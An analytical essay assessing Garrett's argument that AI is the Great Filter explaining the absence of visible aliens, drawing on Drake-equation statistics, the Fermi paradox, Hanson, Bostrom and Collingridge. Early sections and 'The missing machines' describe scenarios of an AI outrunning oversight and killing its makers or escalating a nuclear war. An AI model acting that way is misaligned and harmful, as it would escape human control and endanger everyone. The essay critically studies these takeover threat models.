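# Do technological civilisations miscalculate the effects of transformative technology?

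## What does it mean to say that civilisations miscalculate?

Astronomers have searched for signs of other technological societies for more than sixty years and have found none. The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposed that artificial intelligence (AI) may be the reason, because societies elsewhere build it, lose control of it and disappear before anyone can detect them. He also thought it probable that, once AI systems can redesign themselves without human help, "all technical civilisations will significantly miscalculate the profound effects" of the change. He urged regulation of AI and settlement beyond Earth.

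A technical civilisation is a society that can build technology others could detect across interstellar distances, such as radio. Ours is the only known case. A transformative technology is one that spreads across most of an economy and changes both how fast a society grows and what can destroy it. Garrett counts AI among these, but his argument depends on artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

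### Garrett's argument in steps

Garrett does not number his premises. Laid out in order, they run as follows.

1. Technical civilisations arise elsewhere in the Milky Way. Garrett assumes this at the outset.
2. They develop AI early in their technical history, and ASI some time after. This is also an assumption, and it generalises from Earth.
3. AI advances faster than the settlement of other planets. Progress in AI is mostly a matter of data and computing power, and an AI system could in theory improve itself. Space travel runs into limits of energy, materials and the human body. Garrett thinks ASI could be a few decades away and a self-sustaining settlement many decades, possibly centuries.
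4. Control fails while everyone still lives on one planet. Garrett describes two routes. Rival powers hand military decisions to AI systems, and a conflict escalates into a nuclear war that destroys the machines along with their makers. Or an ASI outruns all oversight and gets rid of its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus, because keeping them alive takes energy and space.
5. The civilisation therefore ends within about 100 to 200 years of becoming able to communicate by radio.

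The last figure is approximate. In a popular article, *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact* (2024), Garrett put the lifetime at under 100 years, counting from 1960, when humans could first send and receive signals between the stars, to 2040, his estimated date for ASI. The Drake equation multiplies a chain of factors to estimate how many civilisations are detectable at once. With either figure, an optimistic version of the equation gives only a handful in the galaxy at any time.

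His wording about the scope of the disaster also varies. In the research paper, "almost all" technical civilisations collapse, while in the popular article "many" could falter. He attributes only the misjudgement to all technical civilisations.

None of the five steps mentions miscalculation. Garrett introduces it later, when discussing regulation. It best supports step 4, because it would explain why a society with everything to lose fails to keep control. But a society could misjudge AI badly, for example by getting its effect on jobs wrong, and still survive. It could also judge the danger correctly and perish because no state dared to stop first. Garrett clearly has underestimation in mind, but a society that overestimated the danger, and gave up useful medicines as a result, would also have miscalculated.

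### What supports the miscalculation premise

Garrett gives three citations and one reason, which is that technology is now changing at a pace he calls unparalleled in the history of science. He offers no measure of that pace. Even if he is right, fast change makes prediction harder, which only means larger errors, with some societies expecting too much harm and others too little. To show that societies err in the same direction, Garrett would need a further reason why people facing rapid change tend to underestimate it.

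Garrett cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who in his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures called the eventual arrival of general-purpose AI the biggest event in human history; the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned in 2014 that AI could end humankind; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who thinks nothing in history has prepared us for superintelligent entities without consciousness. As Garrett reports them, these are warnings about AI, not the studies the premise would need, which would compare what a society expected from a technology with what it got.

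These warnings also weaken the premise to some extent. Hawking described the danger in 2014, so at least some people in one technological civilisation foresaw it. Garrett cites the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI experiments, and notes that companies, policymakers and governments already say regulation is necessary. But warnings from some people don't prove that the people in charge are planning for the danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, complained that many US policymakers seem to think there is nothing to worry about, and that some deny AI poses any risk. He was writing to change their minds, but if his description is fair, some people understand the danger and policymakers are not acting on that knowledge, which is a different problem from nobody having it.

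### Three kinds of miscalculation

From here on, miscalculation means a systematic gap between the effects that decision-makers plan for and the effects that follow. "Systematic" excludes ordinary bad luck. Someone who guesses too low every time they estimate the number of sweets in a jar has a bias that another person could predict and correct, whereas someone whose guesses are sometimes too high and sometimes too low is just inaccurate. A systematic gap can arise in three different ways.

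A forecast error occurs when nobody predicts an effect, or when people predict it wrongly. For example, a couple allow two weeks to renovate each room, but each room takes six.

An ignored warning is a sound prediction that nobody acted on. For example, a mechanic tells a driver that her brake pads are nearly gone, she puts off the repair, and the brakes fail.

Divided interest differs from the other cases because the person deciding makes no mistake. A landlord who fits a cheap, inefficient boiler saves the money he expected to save, but his tenants pay more for heating every winter. Their extra heating bills add up to more than he saved, so the boiler was a bad purchase for landlord and tenants combined.

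The distinction matters mainly because the remedies differ. A better forecast would have helped the couple, but not the driver, who already had a good one, or the tenants, who need a rule or a contract that makes the landlord pay the heating bill.

Garrett's paper contains all three without separating them. He wonders whether civilisations end up "unwittingly triggering calamitous events", which is forecast error. He also cites warnings, which would make this a case of ignored warning if they are sound and nobody acts on them. He observes that governments may put early adoption ahead of safeguards because AI gives them an edge over other countries, which comes close to divided interest.

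An older paper, *Existential Risks* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), gives clearer examples. Bostrom imagined builders who ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. The builders made a forecast error about what their instruction would lead to. By contrast, Bostrom remarked that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union "was predicted but occurred nevertheless", so a better prediction could not have prevented it.

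Amodei comes nearest to describing divided interest when he calls AI "such a glittering prize" that human civilisation finds it very hard to restrain. He points to trillions of dollars a year in possible revenue, and his own company is among those competing for it. Unlike the landlord, however, the builder would also die in an existential catastrophe, an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys their prospects. The builder's interests can still differ from everyone else's. A builder who expects a large share of the gains but risks only one life of their own may accept a gamble that everyone else would refuse. A builder who expects a rival to go ahead regardless also sees little safety in holding back. Either builder could make these choices while forecasting the effects of AI well.

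### "Sometimes", "systematically" and "all"

To show that societies sometimes misjudge a technology, one good example is enough, and hardly anyone would dispute the claim.

Showing that civilisations miscalculate "systematically" requires much more evidence. A researcher would need forecasts recorded before the outcome, a sample of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out, and errors that lean in one direction. A list of famous disasters fails this test because each was chosen for having gone wrong. The sample also has to include technologies that people feared but that turned out mild. For each case, the researcher would have to find out who knew what at the time, to distinguish forecast errors from ignored warnings and divided interests.

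A claim about "all technical civilisations" goes even further beyond the evidence, because testing it directly would require a sample of civilisations, which we don't have. The astronomer Carl Sagan noted in *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1979) that we have information on the evolution of only one civilisation, and that the most important part of that information, that civilisation's future, is unavailable to us.

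Even if each civilisation is very likely to miscalculate, it may not be true that probably all of them do. Suppose each has a 90% chance of miscalculating, independently of the others. The chance that all of them miscalculate is then about 35% for ten civilisations (0.9 to the tenth power) and roughly 1 in 38,000 for a hundred. For it to be more likely than not that all hundred miscalculate, each would need at least a 99.3% chance of doing so.

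The way to avoid this problem is to deny that the cases are independent. If something about self-improving technology prevents any society from foreseeing its effects, then the claim that all civilisations miscalculate is about as probable as the existence of that common cause. Garrett's appeal to the pace of change is best read as an attempt to identify such a cause. It might be right, but we can test it only on Earth, where we don't yet know the outcome, so for now the universal claim is a conjecture that such a cause exists.

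Garrett's advice also suggests a weaker reading. He ends by urging regulation of AI, though he calls it "very difficult, if not impossible to achieve". The advice would be pointless if every civilisation were bound to misjudge AI and fail, so he must think that some civilisation, such as ours, could at least avoid collapse.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a society might gain dangerous powers before it can handle them is much older than current AI. Sagan called this stage "technological adolescence", and he was writing about nuclear arsenals, national rivalries, population growth and environmental damage. He defined technical civilisations as "societies capable of radio astronomy". He and his colleagues estimated that there were about a million of them in the galaxy, though he admitted that such estimates were little better than guesses. He argued that a single message from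 space would show that a society can survive this stage, because the sender had done so.

Some of Sagan's contemporaries inferred from the lack of messages that all technological civilisations destroy themselves. Sagan called that despair "quite premature", because it relied on guessing the intentions of beings far more advanced than us. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) still held that only some perish. He pictured many worlds reaching the same dangerous period, where some civilisations survive by limiting what anyone may do and others do not survive. Garrett departs from Sagan by making a claim about all civilisations.

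The economist Robin Hanson stated the pessimistic inference more carefully in *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998). He listed nine steps from a suitable star system through single-celled life, sexual reproduction and tool-using animals to the colonisation of space. Since nobody seems to have colonised anything we can see, at least one step must be very improbable. The Great Filter is whatever makes it so unlikely that lifeless matter leads to a civilisation visible across space. It may lie in our past, for example if life almost never starts, or in our future, in which case Hanson thought we should take possible disasters such as nuclear war and ecological collapse much more seriously. He concluded that the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the worse our prospects probably are.

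A filter has to be drastic. Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008), a commentary on a later article by Bostrom, gives Rome, which fell to the Goths in 410, as an example of a collapse that was not drastic enough. Europe rebuilt over the following thousand years, a short time for a civilisation that might last millions. Hanson's argument also involves no miscalculation if the filter lies in the past, as it would if the filter were the failure of life to start on a planet. Garrett had to place the filter ahead of us and tie it to a particular technology for misjudgement to play a part. He chose AI, as had two earlier proposals that he cites.

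Bostrom gives the best reason in this literature to expect the errors to be systematic. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or drastically and permanently curtail its potential. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, he argued, because these happened many times and left survivors to learn from them. An extinction leaves no one to correct the mistake that caused it. Whether people make such mistakes in the first place is a separate question. The bomb-builders of the 1940s, for example, worried in advance about igniting the atmosphere, a disaster that had never happened.

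Amodei has since applied Sagan's phrase to AI. He imagines the same story happening on "thousands of worlds", where each civilisation must get through industrialisation and nuclear weapons before it faces thinking machines. But he considers belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling, and thinks humanity's odds are good if people act carefully.

### Two practical questions

Two practical questions are whether to hedge, by limiting the loss if the main expectation proves wrong, and whether the fear is misplaced. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), a reply to Garrett on the same spaceflight website, raises both. It objects to Garrett's word "probable" as "so soaked in our own outlook" and suggests that he may be too pessimistic, but still supports a healthy space programme as insurance. It adds that advanced AI may turn out to be the greatest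 boon humanity has seen, and asks whether AI could make interstellar propulsion possible or cure cancer.

These positions are compatible, because a hedge can be worthwhile even if Garrett is wrong. Let *p* be the probability of the bad outcome, *B* the loss the hedge would prevent if that outcome occurred, and *c* the value given up to hedge. On a simple expected-value view, the hedge is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than *c*. If *B* is large enough, this can hold even when *p* is small. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) similarly argues that, on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value.

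The formula is easy to abuse. If *B* is the whole human future, almost any *p* above zero appears to justify almost any *c*, so it matters a great deal whether there is evidence for the *p* that someone uses. *B* counts only the loss that the measure would prevent, and a settlement destroyed by the same disaster as Earth would prevent none. *c* includes more than money. If caution about AI delayed a cancer treatment by ten years, *c* would include the deaths of people waiting for it.

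## Does the absence of visible aliens show that others misjudged AI?

Nobody has watched another civilisation build AI, so Garrett's only evidence about how such projects turn out elsewhere is the absence of visible aliens. He takes this as a sign that they turn out badly. But this absence is evidence of misjudged AI only if it is more likely under his explanation than under rival ones, such as that life hardly ever begins, or that civilisations handle AI well and then become hard to see.

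### The Fermi paradox

In 1950, during a conversation at Los Alamos, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" Many people expect intelligent life to be common, because the galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars and is old enough for even slow travellers to have crossed it many times. Yet we have found no sign of anyone. This conflict is called the Fermi paradox. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) points out that Fermi only asked a question, and that others had asked it long before him. The earliest explicit statement of the paradox it identifies is David Viewing's, from 1975.

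The conflict disappears if the expectation was wrong, so it matters where the expectation comes from. Usually it comes from the Drake equation:

*N* = *R* × *fp* × *ne* × *fl* × *fi* × *fc* × *L*

- *N* is the number of civilisations in the galaxy that we could detect at a given time.
- *R* is the number of stars that form in the galaxy each year.
- *fp* is the share of stars that have planets.
- *ne* is the average number of planets in each such system where life could exist.
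- *fl* is the share of those planets on which life begins.
- *fi* is the share of living planets on which intelligence evolves.
- *fc* is the share of intelligent species that build technology we could detect.
- *L* is the number of years for which such a civilisation stays detectable.

Multiplying the first six factors on the right gives the number of detectable civilisations that appear each year. Multiplying that rate by *L* gives the number present at once. Similarly, if ten people arrive at a café every hour and each stays half an hour, the café holds about five customers at a typical moment.

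Garrett puts the product of the three astronomical factors at about 0.1, which is fairly well established. He also uses 0.1 for the product of the three biological and social factors, but calls this value highly optimistic and notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. Multiplying the two gives 0.01, or one new civilisation per century, so *N* = 0.01 × *L*. If each civilisation lasts 100 to 200 years, the galaxy holds one or two at a time, and we may be one of them. Radio telescopes cover only a small patch of sky at once, so he concludes that surveys would probably have missed any others.

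### Why silence doesn't reveal a short lifetime

Garrett's arithmetic shows that short lifetimes are consistent with the silence, but not that lifetimes are short, because any small factor can make *N* small. Suppose the three biological and social factors multiply to one in a billion (10⁻⁹) instead of one in ten. A new civilisation then appears once every ten billion years, which is about the age of the galaxy. Even if each lasted 100 million years, *N* would be 0.1 × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁸ = 0.01. That is smaller than on Garrett's figures, although every civilisation would last at least half a million times longer.

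In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) start from optimistic assumptions about how common life and intelligence are. They reason that signals sent from anywhere in the galaxy over the past 100,000 years or so could have reached us by now. From the lack of contact, they derive a lifetime of at most about 5,000 years, 25 times the top of Garrett's range. They stress that this is an upper bound and does not predict how long civilisations last.

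Also, *L* measures how long a civilisation remains detectable, not how long it survives. A society that replaced its transmitters with buried cables would end its *L* even if its whole population survived.

### Putting the uncertainty into the equation

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from putting a single best guess into each slot of the Drake equation, as people usually do. Their toy model multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a civilisation arises around a given star. Each factor could be anything between 0 and 0.2, with all values equally likely. If we use the midpoint, 0.1, for every factor, the chance per star is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should hold about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it holds none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range and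 repeat the calculation many times, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the whole product tiny.

They then did the same for the real equation. They first picked a published estimate for each factor at random, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. That gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. They then repeated the exercise using their own judgement of how uncertain each factor is. The origin of life was the largest source of uncertainty, because nobody knows how often chemistry turns into biology, and they let its rate vary with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The chance of being alone rose to 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. The average number of civilisations per galaxy in this second model is 27 million, but the median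 is 0.32, because a minority of possibilities with very many civilisations pulls the average up.

None of those figures takes into account that we have found no other civilisations. Sandberg and colleagues added this afterwards, using several descriptions of what we have failed to observe. For each description, they also recalculated the share of habitable planets where life begins (*fl*) and the lifetime of a detectable civilisation (*L*).

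| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median *fl* | Median *L* in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1,000,000 |
| No civilisation around 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| No civilisation within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% | 0.000003 | 450,000 |
| No galaxy-scale energy use in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 900,000 |
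| No interstellar settlers have ever reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1,000,000 |

The last two columns matter most for Garrett's argument. As the evidence of emptiness gets stronger, the estimate for the origin of life falls sharply, while the estimate for the lifetime of civilisations barely changes. This is because when the product of several factors is smaller than expected, most of the correction falls on the most uncertain factor, which here is the origin of life. The three conclude that the silence is "only very weak evidence" about whether we will soon go extinct.

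Someone who thinks biologists understand the origin of life fairly well can reject this. The paper acknowledges that its conclusion would change if the uncertainty about the steps already behind us shrank to less than about seven orders of magnitude. Telescopes might reduce it that much. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman, 2020) considers a space telescope that examines about 60 potentially habitable planets. If it found no signs of life, we could say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of such planets are inhabited. If it found life on all 60, and a second search found technology on none, we could say with the same confidence that at most 5% of inhabited planets have detectable technology. The second result would be worrying, because it would place the Great Filter closer to our own stage. It still wouldn't show that AI is the obstacle,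 which could just as well be the evolution of intelligence, a step we have already passed.

### What Olson and Ord infer about survival

The physicist S. Jay Olson and the philosopher Toby Ord, who also co-wrote the Drake equation work, made a more pessimistic calculation. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) models civilisations that spread from galaxy to galaxy in all directions at a constant speed *v*, occupying everything they reach. The chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to do this is *q*, which is lower if civilisations die out before expanding or choose to stay at home.

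They then adopted the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule for reasoning about one's own existence. Under this rule, we should weight possible universes in proportion to how many observers they contain in a situation like ours, that of a young technological species in a region nobody has occupied. Where expansion is common, expanding civilisations fill space early and leave little room for such species, so the rule gives more weight to low values of *q*.

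A short calculation gives the size of the shift. Let *g* be the rate at which civilisations like ours appear in empty space. The number of observers in our position is proportional to *g* multiplied by the fraction of space still unoccupied, which is e^(−*gqv*³*s*), where *s* is a constant set by cosmic history. Olson and Ord had almost no idea what *g* is, so they treated every order of magnitude as equally likely, which means giving each value of *g* a weight of 1/*g*. The *g* and the 1/*g* cancel, and adding up the exponential over all values of *g* leaves 1/(*qv*³*s*). We should therefore divide the probability we gave each value of *q* by *q*, then rescale so that the total is 1. Someone who thought *q* equally likely to be 50% or 5% should become about 91% confident that it is 5%.

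In the model, even a perfect survey that found no expanding civilisations anywhere would not change the estimate of *q*, because the rate *g* is so uncertain that the finding could mean few civilisations ever appeared. The survey would instead change the estimate of how fast civilisations can travel. The pessimism about survival comes from applying the self-indication assumption to our own position, not from the absence of visible expanding civilisations, so people who reject the assumption have no reason to accept the pessimism.

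Those who do accept the argument have no reassuring way to interpret the lower *q*. If expansion requires a civilisation to pass several independent tests, such as surviving nuclear weapons, surviving AI and then wanting to leave, the calculation lowers the chance of passing each one by the same rule, including the chance of surviving AI. Olson and Ord also proposed a way to check their reasoning. The same calculation divides the probability of each top speed *v* by *v*³, so someone who thinks 10% and 90% of the speed of light equally likely should become 99.9% sure of the slower one. If engineers find that very fast interstellar craft are practical, the forecast about speed will be wrong and the forecast about survival will lose its support.

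Hanson and three colleagues have also worked on a model of this kind, which separates "loud" civilisations, which expand and visibly change what they reach, from "quiet" ones, which don't. A species like ours has to arise before an expanding civilisation reaches its region, because afterwards the space is taken. We might also have little warning. In Olson and Ord's equations, the share of expanding civilisations in our past light cone (the region from which light has had time to reach us) that we could see before they got here is 1 − *v*³, where *v* is their speed as a fraction of the speed of light. That is 88% at half the speed of light and only 27% at nine-tenths. The sky could therefore look empty to us even if some civilisations have done very well.

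### The missing machines

Garrett's second route to disaster, in which an ASI gets rid of its makers, has its own problem, because the ASI is still there. It has their technology and presumably better technology soon afterwards. It needs no air or food and can wait out a journey of thousands of years. Garrett concedes in the same paper that a post-biological civilisation would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the galaxy. So the takeover replaces a civilisation we might have seen with one that should be easier to see.

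An ASI that failed soon afterwards might not explain the absence of visible aliens either. The commenter turchin, replying to Raiden's *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (2016), observed that an AI could release self-copying machines before it crashed, and these could keep spreading without it.

Whatever stops the machines also has to work nearly every time. Sandberg and colleagues note that the paradox would hardly change if 99% of civilisations annihilated themselves. Garrett's figures, one new civilisation per century over the last five billion years, give fifty million civilisations. If their fates were independent, each would need a chance below about 1 in 70 million of spreading visibly through the galaxy, either itself or through its machines, for it to be more likely than not that none had done so. Garrett needs these optimistic assumptions to make the silence puzzling, but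 they also make it very hard to explain the silence by AI.

#### War that destroys both

Garrett's other route, a nuclear war that AI systems escalate, avoids the problem of the surviving machine because the war destroys the machines too. The AI has to be capable enough to run an arsenal but still dependent on its makers for electricity and repairs. That is plausible, but only during a particular period in the development of AI. A civilisation that got through that period without a war would go on to build ASI, and we would again have to explain why we see no machines. This route therefore explains their absence only if the war comes first in practically every case.

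To explain the absence of visible aliens, a disaster would also have to prevent another civilisation from arising later on the same planet. Hanson points out in *Our Likely Future Filter* that Earth can support advanced life for about another half a billion years, which is a long time for another civilisation to arise. He thinks a full-scale nuclear war today would not prevent that, so a war could kill billions of people and end our civilisation without being the Great Filter.

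#### AI that stays at home

The other reply is that advanced AI has no wish to expand. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov put forward a version of this in a 2026 article in Russian. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026), Popov expects civilisations to become too complicated for their members to manage, so that they delegate more and more strategic decisions to AI. In his view, dreams of settling the galaxy rest largely on prestige and romance, and a rational AI would see no point in them.

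If Popov is right, we could see no aliens even if no civilisation had misjudged AI, because the makers could be alive and content with their AI's advice not to expand. His argument helps Garrett only if civilisations whose makers kept control would expand visibly, while those run by machines would stay at home. In that case, the absence of visible aliens would suggest that makers had generally lost control. But on Popov's account, makers who kept AI as an adviser would hear the same case against expansion, so it is hard to see why they would behave so differently.

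Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, accepts Popov's point about prestige but thinks a rational AI would still expand as insurance, because doing so might take few resources. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. Sending one probe a year for 10,000 years would cover the 10,000 or so star systems within 100 light years. Probes that built a few copies of themselves on arrival could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, a thousandth of its age.

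He sums up the decision as *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation confined to one place, *V* is the value it puts on surviving and preserving its knowledge and biology, and *c* is the cost of sending the probes. Because *c* is so small, he argues, almost any civilisation that cares about its future should send some. Not all of them have to agree, since a single old civilisation that sent probes could seed a large region.

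The formula makes the decision look easier than it is. Ivliev counts all of *V* as the benefit, but a robotic archive orbiting another star would save only part of what a civilisation values, and nothing of value to an ASI that cared only about a task at home. Against that benefit he counts the energy of motion, but not slowing down at the other end, making machines that last 10,000 years, or the risk that the probes become a danger. He does discuss that last risk, which Sagan and William Newman raised in 1983, and replies that a careful AI would allow only limited copying. Hanson describes another risk, that the descendants of colonists could become strange and powerful and might return to contest control of the home world. An AI that wanted to stay in charge at home would therefore have a good reason, unrelated to prestige, to launch nothing.

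Hanson himself suspects that a substantial part of the Great Filter still lies ahead of us, and that its largest component is a stable world government that stops anyone leaving. Cultures are merging and states are becoming more capable and more centralised, and he expects these trends to continue even if human-level AIs come to dominate society. Once innovation ran out, such a government would only need to keep control, and might do so indefinitely. A reader of his post doubted that any regime could last half a billion years. The regime would also have to stop every small, cheap probe of the kind Ivliev describes. But if Hanson is right, a civilisation can fall silent because its rulers' plans succeeded. His view also raises a problem for Garrett's call for strict global regulation of AI, because an authority able to police every laboratory on Earth might also be able to close the launch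 sites.

Ivliev thinks expansion would be quiet, with small probes, low power and long periods of dormancy. He is right that surveys of other galaxies would miss this. One survey of 100,000 galaxies found none where a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight, which rules out only very conspicuous civilisations. He also concludes that no old civilisation within reach of us ever developed self-extending industry in space, since we would expect to find its artefacts nearby. Yet he says that searches for artefacts are underdeveloped and that a small inactive probe would be very hard to spot. Quieter expansion would make our failure to notice it weaker evidence that it never happened. The same problem applies to Garrett, because if machines that had killed their makers would expand this quietly, the sky would look as it does now whether or not they exist.

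### How Garrett's own explanation changed

Garrett (2025) has since published a different explanation of the silence in *Blink and you'll miss it*. The paper suggests that advanced civilisations may be abundant and long-lived, and that we fail to see them because they soon stop using any technology our instruments can detect. He calls this a "transcendence filter" and contrasts it with explanations based on rarity or self-destruction.

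The model behind it is simple. Suppose a civilisation's level of technology, *K*, grows exponentially at a rate α. Below some level *K*min its signals are too weak for us to detect across interstellar distances, and above some level *K*max it uses methods we don't know how to look for. The time it spends between the two is the detection window, τ:

τ = (1/α) × ln(*K*max/*K*min)

The rate α equals ln 2 divided by the time technology takes to double. Garrett assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete. That is about 20 doublings, so the window between the two lasts about 20 doubling times. If technology doubles every 100 years, as he supposes for a pre-industrial society, the window lasts about 2,000 years. A doubling time of 25 years gives 500 years, and one of five years, his figure for the early AI era, gives 100. *SETI's blind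 spot* (Garrett 2026) gives a window of less than about 20 years for machine civilisations that double their technology every year or faster. The millionfold figure is a guess, but changing it has little effect. Raising it to 10¹⁵ would mean about 50 doublings, which would lengthen the 100-year window only to about 250 years.

The 2025 paper then replaces *L* with τ in the Drake equation. As in the 2024 paper, the other factors multiply to 0.01, and a window of 100 to 200 years gives one or two detectable civilisations. The difference is that the civilisations in the 2024 paper are dead by the end of that window, while those in the 2025 paper may survive for eons afterwards. Since the arithmetic is the same in both cases, we can't use the silence to determine which account is correct.

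The two accounts are compatible. In 2025 Garrett still allows that control of AI may "prove elusive" and that a machine civilisation might carry on without its creators. But whether the creators survive is now a separate question, and the formula for τ doesn't depend on the answer.

Earth's history gives the newer account some support. From about 1930 to 1990, our radio emissions were dominated by a small number of powerful broadcasting transmitters, which produce the kind of signal most searches look for. Since then we have moved towards huge numbers of weak digital devices that spread their signals over many frequencies. This shift made us harder to find by the usual methods within a few decades, without a catastrophe.

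The window model is less able to explain the absence of signs that don't depend on the type of technology. All use of energy ends up as heat, so a civilisation that captured most of its star's light would glow in the infrared whatever technology it used. Garrett acknowledges this and recommends searching for such heat. He also lists other things that could keep a civilisation visible for longer, including automatic beacons and a decision to halt development. In 2024, however, he took the apparent absence of civilisations spanning whole galaxies as support for a filter that stops them within a few centuries. If he now supposes that they live for eons while their abilities grow exponentially, he needs to explain why they use so little energy. Perhaps they become very efficient or hit physical limits, but neither follows from the formula.

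Exponential growth may be the wrong assumption. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) explores the idea that technology runs into limits, so other civilisations can build only modest things and have less reason to explore. On that view, a civilisation might fear being destroyed by superintelligence but never develop it. That civilisation would also have miscalculated, by overestimating the technology, and we would be no more likely to see it.

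## Why might a whole society misjudge a technology?

We can't tell from the silence of the sky whether other civilisations misjudged AI. Garrett's premise therefore needs a mechanism, some feature of technology or of societies that leads societies to misjudge technology. The mechanism has to bias errors in one direction, and to support a claim about all technical civilisations, it also has to apply to beings whose minds and politics may be nothing like ours. Writers on technology and risk have proposed several mechanisms, some of which could make societies too cautious as easily as not cautious enough.

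### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Britain, described one possible reason in 1980. While a technology is young, people could easily change how it develops, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, people depend on the technology and, in his words, "control has become costly and slow". Similarly, the planner of a new town can move a road by redrawing a line, but doesn't know where the traffic will go. Thirty years later the traffic pattern is known, but moving the road would mean demolishing houses.

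The planner's early mistake is a forecast error. The later failure to fix it could have several explanations. If the planner's successors hear sound predictions of gridlock and do nothing, they have ignored a warning. If homeowners block a new road while commuters sit in traffic, the two groups have conflicting interests. If demolishing the houses would cost more than the congestion does, leaving the road alone may be the right decision.

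Ignorance alone doesn't make errors lean one way, because a planner who knows nothing about traffic may build too much road or too little. The dilemma needs a further step, and a plausible one is that people develop a technology for a benefit they already have in mind. They look for that benefit from the start, but discover side effects through use. People also discover unplanned benefits through use, so this creates a tendency at most.

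Early ignorance is also rarely complete. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), say that the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes may come from similar decisions about other technologies, so our planner could study older towns. Genus and Stirling think that later writers often cite the dilemma but neglect much of what Collingridge proposed to do about it. He advised keeping several options open, choosing technologies that still perform tolerably when people make errors, and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. Late control also sometimes works. The essay *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* describes an application of existing hardware and software that the original developers probably didn't foresee and that regulators dealt with afterwards.

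The dilemma should affect most civilisations, because it depends more on technology than on psychology. Some effects of a technology appear only when many people use it, and by then they have built other things that depend on it. The dilemma would be less severe for a society that adopted inventions very slowly or could simulate their effects very well.

### When one mistake is enough

Collingridge's remedies help a society correct its mistakes, so they work only if the society survives them. Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot deal with extinction, because nobody is left to learn from it. He later asked, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), whether we should expect to make a mistake that our society does not survive.

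He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back once we've drawn it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing terrible acts, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output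 lasting over a decade.

Bostrom distinguishes four ways this could happen, and only some of them involve misjudgement.

- **Type 0, or "surprising strangelets".** A technology carries a hidden risk. The people in charge would go ahead even if they coordinated perfectly, because they believe the benefits exceed the costs, and they are wrong. This is forecast error in its purest form.
- **Type 1, or "easy nukes".** Mass destruction becomes so easy that a handful of malicious people can bring down civilisation.
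- **Type 2a, or "safe first strike".** Powerful actors gain the ability to cause devastation and also a strong incentive to use it, as when striking first is the only way to survive a nuclear war.
- **Type 2b, or "worse global warming".** Very many actors each gain from doing a little damage, and the damage adds up. This is divided interest on a global scale.

In Bostrom's Type 1 scenario, a civilisation can perish without misjudging anything, because everyone who matters might fully understand the danger and still fail to contain it. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had also found a way to make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have to explain why, which would spread the secret.

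Our record of drawing many balls and no black one is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose people have made 10,000 major inventions without a black ball, and that future inventions resemble past ones. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, puts the chance that the next *m* inventions are all safe, after *n* safe ones, at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The next invention is then 99.99% likely to be safe, but the next 10,000 have only about a 50% chance of all being safe.

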